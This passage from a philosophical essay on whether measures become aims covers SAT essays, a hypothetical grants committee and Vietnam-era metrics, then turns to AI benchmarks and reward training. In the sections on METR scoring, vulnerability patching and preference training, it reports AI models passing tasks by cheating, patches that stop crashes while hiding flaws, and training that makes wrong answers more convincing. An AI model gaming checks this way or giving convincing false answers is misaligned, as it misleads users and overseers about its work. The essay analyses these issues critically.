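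The SAT essay also became a better predictor before the College Board largely dropped it. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) studied more than 180,000 students at 171 institutions for the College Board in *Validity of SAT Essay Scores for Predicting First-Year Grades*. They found that scores on the new essay, which gave students 50 minutes to analyse a text, added useful information to the reading and writing score. For some groups of students, the essay improved predictions of English and writing grades by more than 30 percent. It was expensive to mark because two trained people read each essay, and a third stepped in if they disagreed by more than a point. Less than two years after the study, the College Board stopped offering the essay except in states that used it to assess their schools. In *An Update on Reducing and Simplifying Demands on Students*, it explained that students had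 other ways to show they could write.

The College Board dropped the SAT essay even though essays had become easier to mark. Andrew Ho, a testing expert at Harvard, told the Gazette that scannable text and other technology have made it easier and more efficient to set short answers and essays. If the available techniques decided what people counted, the essay should have become more common.

According to Higher Ed Dive's *SAT scores are up across the board*, the digital SAT introduced in 2024 takes just over two hours instead of three, and its reading passages have 25 to 150 words instead of 400 to 750. The College Board found that the shorter passages did not meaningfully affect pupils' performance. If that is right, colleges lose little by the change, but teachers preparing pupils for the test now have less reason to assign long texts. A measure can therefore be good enough for choosing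 students and still be a poor aim for a school.

The third premise is false as stated. In these cases people decided what to count, and they paid for instruments that didn't exist or that others distrusted, as American officials did when they built the Hamlet Evaluation System. The premise does hold in a narrower form, since most people who work with a figure had no part in deciding that it would be available. The teacher who set a weekly essay in 2006 had not asked for the essay test and had no say when it disappeared.

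### A committee with one column

According to the fourth premise, an aim acquired by default functions as a chosen end. Whether it does depends on what "aim" means. An observer can often infer an aim from what people do, but an end that people endorse is one they would give as a reason if asked why they were doing it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used this sense of the question "Why?" to explain intentional action in *Intention* (1957).

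Suppose a charity wants to improve health in a poor region. Its grants committee compares proposals on a form with four columns, for the number of people reached, the improvement in their health, how long the improvement will last, and the risk of failure. Applicants fill in only the first column, because the others are hard to estimate. A radio campaign would reach 50,000 people, a travelling clinic 2,000, and a home nursing service 150. The committee funds the radio campaign, and for the next five years it always picks the proposal that reaches the most people.

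As long as the column is there, the committee's decisions don't show what it is aiming for. An observer would say it aims to reach as many people as possible, but it would make the same decisions if it wanted better health and thought the number of people reached was the best available guide to it, or if it just wanted to finish quickly.

One month, a software update deletes the column. What the members do next is better evidence of what they were after:

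| Reaction | What it suggests they wanted |
|---|---|
| They ask what each proposal would do for people's health | Better health, with the column as a proxy |
| They rank the proposals by something else on the form, such as the size of the budget | A ranking that is easy to defend, whatever it is based on |
| They pay someone to work out how many people each proposal would reach | To reach as many people as possible |

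Suppose instead that the column stays, but a study finds that people's health has improved no more in places the charity reached than in places it did not. If the members are dismayed and look for a better guide, they wanted better health all along. If they reply that their job is to reach people, they have adopted the number as an end. Nguyen would call this value capture if they once cared about health and the form changed what they wanted. Or they might agree that the number means nothing but use it again next month, because they have forty proposals to get through and no other way to rank them.

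That last committee has the kind of default end the rescue argument requires. Its members act on an aim that none of them endorses, and it still determines which proposals they select after they learn that it has no connection with their purpose.

Winner describes a 1966 study of the American bombing of North Vietnam by the Institute for Defense Analysis, which advised the Pentagon. Intelligence reports gave the number of bridges, roads and railways destroyed, but didn't cover how the damage affected the enemy's ability and will to fight in the South. The institute found "no measurable direct effect" on that ability, and thought the raids had strengthened popular support for the North Vietnamese government. By the following spring McNamara was recommending less bombing, which suggests he had been using the damage as a proxy for weakening the enemy. The raids went on until late 1968, but this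 doesn't show that the other officials had made destroying bridges their end, because some also wanted to put pressure on the North in negotiations or avoid a quarrel with the generals.

The University of California deleted a column in 2020, when it stopped using the SAT in admissions. It later made the change permanent because of concerns that scores reflected race and family wealth more than a student's ability to succeed. *Why more students are taking the SAT* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the university is now considering a return to testing, after faculty complained that many new students lack basic mathematics and reasoning skills. They are concerned that students can't follow their courses, and nobody in the dispute seems to want high scores for their own sake. This is the first reaction in the table, so the scores were still a proxy after decades of use.

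### What a chosen end does

A chosen end and an aim acquired by default can both rank options, but a chosen end also lets people explain why they did something and notice when their measure has gone wrong. A committee member who wants better health can say why she prefers the travelling clinic to a radio campaign that nobody listens to. A member who only follows the column of figures can't object to it, because he has nothing to compare it with.

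This seems to be a problem for the defender. If the members don't endorse the default, it serves only some of the functions of a chosen end. If they do endorse it, they appear to have chosen it after all, and their choice of method depends on an end that somebody accepted, as it must if the ends-relativity objection is right.

But people can endorse an end without having chosen it. The political theorist Jon Elster explored this possibility in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Similarly, the committee members might gradually come to care about the number of people reached because it was the only thing they could compare. They would sincerely give it as their reason, but nobody would have weighed it against anything else, so the fourth premise could be true of them.

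The rescue argument is therefore most plausible where the measure has changed what people want. But people whose wants have changed are hard to tell apart from people who are only following incentives or habit. Even a committee that sincerely wants to reach people can reconsider if a doctor comes to the meeting and describes the patients it turned down.

### Whether failing to choose is a choice

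A critic of Ellul could reply that the committee chose the radio campaign by not asking for anything better. Jean-Paul Sartre held that not choosing is still a choice. William James made a more limited claim in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He called an option "forced" when there is no way to avoid choosing, and argued that leaving such a question open is itself a decision, with the same risk of losing the truth as answering yes or no. The committee's situation is forced in roughly this sense, because the charity has to give the money to someone, and the radio campaign gets it if the members do not discuss what they want.

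But this doesn't prove that the members chose to maximise the number of people reached. Ellul claims that nobody weighs the alternatives and selects among them, and a member who has never noticed the empty columns hasn't done that. If every failure to consider something counts as a choice, automatism is false by definition, and the critic has learned nothing about how the committee works.

If a new member asks why three of the columns are always blank, and the chair says that filling them in would take too long, the committee has considered an alternative and rejected it. From then on it is choosing to go without the information, though the choice may be reasonable, because the time might be better spent on other things. The same is true of the SAT. Whatever was true in 1926, the College Board could not claim after the teachers' warnings in the 1970s that it had overlooked writing, and it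 gave its reasons when it ended the essay.

### Who answers for a default

People are often responsible for things they didn't choose. If a gardener forgets to water the plants and they die, the owner can blame him, though he never decided to let them die. The King didn't water them either, but nobody blames him, because it wasn't his job. In the same way, the person responsible for a default aim is usually the one whose job was to set the aim. For the charity, that would be the trustees or the chair, more than the clerk who designed the form.

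In a large organisation it can be hard to find that person. Winner mentions a presidential panel in the late 1960s that studied the Defense Department and often couldn't discover where officials had made important decisions. He also describes how responsibility disappeared after the killing of civilians at My Lai. Lieutenant William Calley, on trial for the killings, argued that he was a small part of a vast organisation, while the men far above him said they hadn't known what was happening. Winner remarks that, by these arguments, people were more innocent both the closer they were to the deed and the farther they were from it.

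Calley's court martial convicted him in 1971, so it did not accept that being part of a system removes responsibility. The court's view is sensible, but it does not refute automatism. If someone can be to blame for an aim he never considered, then finding a person to blame does not show that anyone chose the aim. Automatism does not excuse the trustees either, since they ought to have looked at the form.

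### What remains of automatism

The full rescue argument fails because people often decide what to count, and because a default usually serves only some of the functions of a chosen end. Three weaker versions of the argument remain defensible.

The first is automatism within an organisation. A teacher whose school judges her by exam scores, or an officer whose general judges him by the number of enemy dead, has little say in the measure and strong reasons to adopt whatever method raises it. But somebody above them chose the measure. This version is therefore consistent with the ends-relativity objection, and the only difference is that the person who sets the end may be remote from the people who choose the methods.

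The second is automatism for a time. Until someone asks what a figure is for, people can let it settle one decision after another, as the charity did with the number of people reached. The third is automatism until the harm becomes visible, as happened at the English hospital where eye patients lost their sight because follow-up appointments were delayed. Ministers had chosen the target there, but harm can stay hidden in the same way when nobody has chosen the aim. The harm falls outside the count, so people who rely on the count are likely to notice it late.

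These last two versions do answer part of the ends-relativity objection, provided that nobody had chosen the aim. While the default lasts, "most efficient" has a definite meaning, because people compare the methods by a particular result. The committee's habit settled which result counts without anyone deciding, whereas the objection said that someone had to settle this first.

These cases don't support Ellul's claim that the better method is indisputable, or that this must happen everywhere. How long a default lasts depends on who examines it and whether anyone can change it. The University of California, for example, changed its admissions rules several times in fifty years. Outsiders can also reject the aim. A mother whose child the travelling clinic would have treated can agree that the radio campaign reached 50,000 people and still deny that it was the better use of the money.

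## Benchmark scores and output counts in AI development

A company that trains AI systems is in much the same position as the charity's grants committee. It wants systems that are capable, useful and safe, but nobody has defined those words precisely enough to settle whether this month's version is better than last month's. But the company can get a benchmark score within hours. If the second and third premises of the rescue argument are right, we would expect AI developers to pursue such scores because they have no other end they can act on, and we would expect that nobody decided which scores are available.

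### How people build a benchmark

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a way of scoring that a research community adopts to compare AI models. The makers of a benchmark start with an ability, such as mathematical reasoning. They collect questions that seem to require it, write down the correct answers, and set rules for marking each answer and adding up the marks. A model that gets 430 of 500 questions right scores 86 percent.

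At each step in building a benchmark, its makers replace something broad with something narrower. Mathematical reasoning becomes a list of problems, and a good solution becomes a final number that matches a stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI that produces text. In 81.3 percent of them, a program marked at least some answers by checking for an exact match. This method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to a good argument with a slip in the last line.

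### How scores become aims

Developers publish tables of benchmark scores when they launch a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 different benchmarks in 139 launch announcements that 11 developers made in 2025. The most common, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in nearly half of the announcements.

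Companies use benchmark scores to choose which programming tools to buy, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are one factor in deciding which general-purpose models pose risks to society as a whole. According to Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, firms have reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a top score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

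Most of these people can't test ten models themselves, so they are like the distant donors who knew a law school only by its rank. They may also misread the numbers. Researchers with years of experience in machine translation have a rough idea how good a translation with a given score will be, but a hospital manager buying a translation tool does not. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) warns that such a manager might take a high score to mean that the tool no longer makes dangerous mistakes.

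A developer therefore has a reason to want high scores even if its researchers doubt them, but it has some freedom to choose which scores to show. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2 percent of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and that 38.5 percent each appeared in only one announcement. Developers also disagreed about what a benchmark was for. The makers of LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. The company xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

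The announcements contain only what companies want the public to see, so they don't show which scores guide the engineers. But they suggest that companies pick counts that make them look better than their rivals, more than that they pursue whatever they can count.

### The McNamara fallacy by name

At least two groups of researchers have accused their own fields of the McNamara fallacy. Dietmar Jannach and Christine Bauer did so in "Escaping the McNamara Fallacy", a 2020 article about recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Researchers usually judge such a program by hiding some of the ratings people have given and checking how well it predicts them. This requires only old data, whereas finding out whether the suggestions help anyone requires trying them on people. A program that always suggests the sequel to the last film someone watched may predict well without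 helping, because the viewer would have found the sequel anyway.

The other case comes from materials science. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, 2025) lists Yankelovich's four steps and states that many benchmarks suffer from the fallacy because people build what is easiest to build. Researchers often judge a model that proposes new materials by how accurately it predicts the energy involved in forming them, which computers can calculate in bulk. Many benchmarks leave out whether a chemist could make the material, which depends on the available ingredients and the reactions that lead to it. A model can therefore rise in the rankings while suggesting materials that nobody can make, which the paper calls "phantom progress".

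They give good evidence for the first two steps of the fallacy, but not for the last two. Few materials scientists would say that it doesn't matter whether anyone can make a material. But as with the library council, their research can drift towards a different aim even if no one believes anything false.

### Whether the scores measure what their makers claim

Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks and found that more than half had appeared since 2023. Much of the criticism concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 53.4 percent of the articles introducing a benchmark offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

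The review also bears on the third premise. In 12.3 percent of the benchmarks, the makers took all their questions from readily available data, and in another 27.0 percent they took some. This can distort a test without anyone noticing. Pupils sit the mathematics competition without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score on it does not show how well the model handles awkward ones. But in 55.2 percent of the benchmarks, the makers decided what the test should cover and picked at least some questions to fit, so convenience did not decide the contents of most benchmarks.

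Only 16.0 percent of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a test's 500 questions are a random sample of those its makers might have asked, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a two-point lead may be luck. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, as Burden (2024) explains in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, so two models that both get 99 percent on an easy test may differ greatly in ability.

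*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed about as closely as benchmarks for the same one, and safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models differently. One widely used test of social bias, often the only bias test that companies report for a commercial model, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

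A more innocent explanation of the result for capabilities is that the models ranged from very small to very large, and a much larger model is usually better at nearly everything, just as a sixteen-year-old will beat a six-year-old in both history and chemistry. The result would also help a defender of automatism, because if every capability test ranks the models in the same order, it hardly matters which test a developer adopts, and nobody needs to choose an end before saying which model is best. But companies mostly compete with models of similar ability, whose order is more likely to depend on the test, and the choice of test clearly matters for safety.

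### SWE-bench and its two successors

SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. It uses 2,294 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the report and the code as it stood before programmers fixed the fault, and it writes a change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the change has broken nothing else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model solved about 2 percent of the problems.

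OpenAI suspected that some of the problems in SWE-bench were unfair. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem, and published 500 as a new benchmark in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The company wanted a fairer test because its safety policy treated the ability to do software work unaided as a sign of a riskier model. Its GPT-4o model solved about a third of the 500.

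Developers soon made the Verified set a standard entry in their launch tables, and The Decoder, a news site, describes American and Chinese companies competing on it for small leads. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reported that engineers had examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of the problems.

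The most common flaw was a test that required one particular solution. In one problem, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug using a function with a different name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

These 82 or so problems made up about 16 percent of the benchmark. If everything else in it was sound, a model that solved every fair problem and no unfair one would have scored about 84 percent, so the leading models could gain little more by solving fair problems. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 unfair problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a detail that the model remembered from the project's release notes, as its written reasoning showed. The projects are public, and developers train their models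 on public code. All the leading models OpenAI checked, including those of its rivals Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better and Anthropic had the 80.9 percent score. But OpenAI published examples that anyone could check, and its own models were contaminated too.

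It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI used *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* to withdraw its recommendation of a coding benchmark. Automated checks had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was faulty. According to The Decoder, one task description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

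The best model's score of 80.3 percent means it solved about 587 tasks. Even by the lower estimate of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete work. Such tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, so subtracting the broken tasks would not correct the total.

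Both benchmarks failed partly because their makers reused existing tests. Programmers had written each test to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. Thousands of these tests were free, which is the kind of convenience the third premise describes. But the engineers who audited them were expensive, and OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

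### Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks the models from these votes. Since people ask whatever they like, there is no fixed set of answers for a model to memorise.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued that large companies had advantages on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. They examined about 2 million votes on 243 models. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and release only the one they liked best, and Meta tested 27 before it launched its Llama 4 models. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the data from the votes and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models that anyone can download had received 29.7 percent between them. When the researchers trained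 a model on more of this data, its win rate on questions like the Arena's rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, though they measured this with an automatic test, not live votes. Several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors. It said that developers could test as many versions as they liked, but that LMArena published scores only for released versions, so nobody could simply report a lucky result.

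Luck can matter when a company tests many versions. If 27 versions are equally good and each score is off by a random amount, typically 10 points, the top score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's rule helps because people keep voting after the release, so the error should shrink. But if the versions differ, the company also ends up with the one that is best at winning votes, and a long or flattering answer may win votes without being more useful. More votes would not correct that. Llama 4 showed a cruder version of the problem when Meta advertised the score of a version it had tuned for conversation, while the version people could download ranked far lower.

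### Choices inside a score

One test can also give several scores. METR, an American non-profit, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

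In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 50 hours. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30, and passes the other 30 by finding the expected answers. If the cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 percent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 50 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer. If the testers discard those attempts, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57 percent. Someone who wants to use the model for honest work would prefer the first rule, while someone who wants to know what it might manage by any means would look at the others.

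Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating. Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently, and its *SWE-bench Verified* describes how it cuts off the model's internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. A human programmer would normally be allowed to use both.

The rule for adding up marks matters as much. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports on a benchmark that researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities made from 273 programming requests that had given real users trouble. They split the requests into 2,331 criteria, about 8.5 each. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 69.9 percent of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 26.4 percent of the tasks. The average might matter to a user who can finish the job himself, but one who can't program would care about how often the model meets every criterion.

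Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of AI agents repairing 112 real security bugs. Many benchmarks check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does, which is convenient to measure but doesn't show that the bug is fixed. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time but passed the tests written by the software's maintainers only about 61 percent of the time. A patch can stop a crash by rejecting any unusual input, which leaves the flaw in place and breaks legitimate uses. The researchers call a patch that hides the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because its users think they are safe.

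GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, lets users make one of these choices for themselves. Its benchmark for AI code reviewers, described in Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), records precision *P*, the share of a reviewer's comments that match known faults, and recall *R*, the share of the known faults it finds. It combines them in the standard formula

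*F* = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

where a higher β gives more weight to finding faults and a lower one to avoiding false alarms. Suppose reviewer A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4, and reviewer B has 0.5 and 0.7.

| β | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Suppose classifier A raises fewer false alarms and classifier B misses fewer cases. A is better if false alarms matter more, and B is better otherwise, so the right choice depends on the user's purpose. On most leaderboards that rank by F-score, however, β, the weight given to recall relative to precision, is fixed before the user sees the ranking.

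### Counting what AI produces

Companies also count how much their AI systems write. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company measured this share itself, and even an exact share doesn't measure how much work people were spared. If an engineer still writes the usual 1,000 lines and an AI system adds 4,000 lines of tests, the AI's share is 80 percent, but the engineer has saved no time.

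Another common unit is the pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it joins the main code. He et al. (July 2026) studied a firm with a "2x" target that it measured in pull requests. An engineer could meet the target by doing twice as much useful work or by splitting each change in two. Splitting changes would not require a false report, just as the coastal patrols reported nothing false when they searched crowded fishing boats.

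In 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but raised releases, the software versions published for others to use, by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If activity rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, each release took more than twice as much activity as before.

This does not prove that the extra activity was wasted. Each release may contain more improvements, or colleagues may be unable to check changes as fast as AI systems write them. Downloads are also a doubtful measure, because people have only so much use for new software. But a manager who looked only at activity would think the programmers had nearly tripled their output.

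Pull requests exist so that colleagues can check each other's work, and managers get a count of them as a by-product. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general mistake of recording something accurately for one purpose and then treating it as evidence for another. The third premise explains well why firms count pull requests rather than satisfied users. The second explains this less well at the firm with the "2x" target, because somebody there set the target.

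### What benchmarks are good for

Without benchmarks, buyers and researchers would have to rely on advertising and personal impressions. Wohnig and colleagues are severe critics, but they credit public leaderboards with "spurring significant breakthroughs in AI". A small laboratory can show that its idea works by beating a famous company on the same questions. Public tests also let outsiders find mistakes. OpenAI could show that the SWE-bench tasks were faulty because anyone could read them, whereas outsiders cannot check a company's private opinion that its new model is better.

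High scores also turned out to be informative. The software company Snowflake thought that public benchmarks were too unlike its own work, since the projects in them had about 3,000 source files and its main code base had 63,000. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes how it made a test from 65 real changes written by its engineers. The best AI agent solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. That agent was Snowflake's own product running on an Anthropic model, so the company had an interest in the result. But the test also showed that attempts at changes involving both Java and C++ succeeded 55 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Java alone, which the public Python test could not have shown.

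GitHub first tries changes to its reviewing tool on its benchmark, then tests the promising ones with users, whose response remains its final measure. One change that scored better on the benchmark also did better with users, and 8 percent more of the tool's comments led programmers to alter their code. Because an AI model judged which comments had this effect, the figure is still a proxy, but it is closer to what GitHub wants than the benchmark score is.

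### One benchmark after another

Developers can evidently give up a measure. OpenAI created the Verified set, abandoned it in eighteen months, and withdrew its support for the replacement five months later. Each time it asked whether the scores still reflected what models could do, so it was treating them as a proxy. This is evidence against the second premise, because an organisation that wanted only the count would have had no reason to pay engineers to discredit it.

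Developers usually replace a benchmark with another benchmark. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that leading benchmarks often become too easy to be informative within two years, and they recommend a steady supply of new ones. A company that replaces its benchmarks this way still aims to improve the model, but it may also still recognise improvement only when a score goes up. Each new test may continue to leave out abilities that are hard to score, such as noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong thing.

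Some developers also keep reporting scores on benchmarks that others have criticised. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the exam's appearances in launch announcements came after this report, and they infer that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. The inference is weak because the exam had come out only that January, so its use would probably have grown anyway. But some of the developers who adopted it later must have known about the problem, and they may have needed a score that their rivals were also reporting.

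The result for the third premise is the same as for the school exams. People decided to build SWE-bench, to pay for its audits and to write private tests like Snowflake's. Most of those who use the scores had no part in these decisions, and a small firm choosing a programming tool can't afford to make its own test. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail listing known faults, checks for leaked answers and hidden requirements in the tests. Buyers could then see what others had decided for them, but they would still have to work out whether the tasks resembled their own.

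## Reward signals in AI training

Training an AI model is the purest case of a measure becoming an aim, because the process adjusts the model to raise a number and nothing else affects the adjustment. A company that distrusts a leaderboard can try the programming tools on its own code and buy the one its engineers prefer. The charity's grants committee might change its mind if a doctor described the patients it had turned down. The doctor's description would have no effect on a training process until someone turned it into a score.

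### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes by picking one word or part of a word after another, with probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, trainers give the model's answers a score, called the reward, and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal answers, and then scores its answers to new prompts with several reward signals at once.

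A model with one parameter shows why only the reward matters. Suppose it answers a certain question in one of two ways, A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*, and the parameter θ sets *p* by the standard formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If A earns a reward of *r*ₐ and B earns *r*ᵦ, a small increase in θ changes the average reward at the rate

*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)

Training adjusts θ to raise the average reward. If answer A gets a reward of 1, answer B gets 0 and the model gives each half the time, the average changes with θ at a rate of 0.25, and training makes A more likely. If both get 1, the rate is zero and training makes neither more likely, even if A is true and B is a plausible lie.

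Training selects only by the reward, but it can still change behaviour that nobody rewards. The same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so a model rewarded for long answers about history may start to write at length about chemistry too. The finished model may also fail to do what the reward favours. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that trained models will always deviate from their specified objective, however well it is specified. A model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, it learns from a limited sample of cases, and training stops before it finds the best possible parameters.

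### Ratings from people

Trainers often base the reward on people's preferences, usually by asking people which of two answers they prefer. People can't compare all the answers that training produces, so trainers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. If two answers' scores differ by *d*, the predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), which is about 73 percent for a difference of 1 and 88 percent for a difference of 2. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is therefore a proxy for people's preferences, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answer.

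*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that when rewards are based on human preferences, the same answer can earn different rewards because raters disagree. If 70 people in 100 prefer a short answer and the other 30 prefer a long one, always rewarding the short answer will be wrong for 30 of them, and no fixed rule can be right for everyone.

Raters can reward only what they notice. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two small, publicly available models through the stages of training. The models became much more accurate, but training on preferences made some of their wrong answers harder to recognise. On school mathematics problems, the score for how well raters judged one class of wrong answers from one model fell from 0.717 to 0.602. The raters were other language models, and people might have done better, though those who can't check the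 working have little to go on except how convincing it looks.

### Answer keys and tests

When a program can check an answer, trainers don't need people to judge it. They can compare a mathematics answer with a stored solution, or run code against a set of tests. AI researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards.

*rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems whose answers can be checked using only the problem itself from those that a program can check only with extra information. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking at its rows, columns and boxes. Checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem usually requires an answer key, so somebody must have solved the problem first.

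A program can check answers far faster than a person can judge them. Suppose a training run needs a million rewards. A program that took a hundredth of a second to check each answer would finish in under three hours, while a nurse who took five minutes over each would need about 42 working years. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) contrasts mathematics and software, where exact checks can provide rewards in large numbers, with healthcare and business, where people or large AI models have to judge the answers. It concludes that this judging is prohibitively expensive for training models on the same scale.

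### Whether any goal can become a reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected total of a single number that the learner receives at each step. If that is true, a trainer could in principle turn any end into a reward.

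In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of possible courses of events, including gambles between them. They prove that a reward for each step can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Most of the examples in the table's last column are invented.

| Condition | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
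| Completeness | Of any two options, the person prefers one or likes them equally | A judge who can't rank justice against mercy and doesn't think them equally good |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in a circle | A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup |
| Independence | Mixing the same third possibility into both options doesn't reverse a preference | A taxi firm that wants fast trips but limits its average energy use |
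| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is as good as the middle one | A passenger who won't accept any risk of a crash, however small, for a faster trip |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Earlier events can change how much later ones matter, but not which later ones are better | A guest who wants fish one night and meat the other, in either order |

The taxi firm breaks independence because its limit applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 10 units of energy. The firm prefers a slow route that uses 10 units to a fast one that uses 12. But if a coin toss decides whether the taxi makes this trip or a short one that uses 2 units, the average with the fast route is only 7, so the firm prefers that route.

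No reward for each meal by itself can express the guest's simple wish. If the reward for meat is higher than the reward for fish, so that meat is the better choice on the night after fish, it is also higher on the night after meat, and the guest would get meat two nights in a row. Trainers can often solve this by letting the reward depend on the previous night's meal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that rewards based only on the present situation can't express some tasks, and it provides efficient methods for determining which tasks they can express.

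When a ranking meets all five conditions, the value of a course of events is the reward for its first step plus the value of everything afterwards, with that later value multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount from the ranking. In their account, the goal can belong to someone other than the learner, as when a designer trains a model.

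So the theorem starts from a ranking that somebody already has. It can turn an end into a number, but it can't supply the end. It also covers only what the designer observes. If a true answer and a convincing false one look the same to the designer, they rank equally and earn the same reward.

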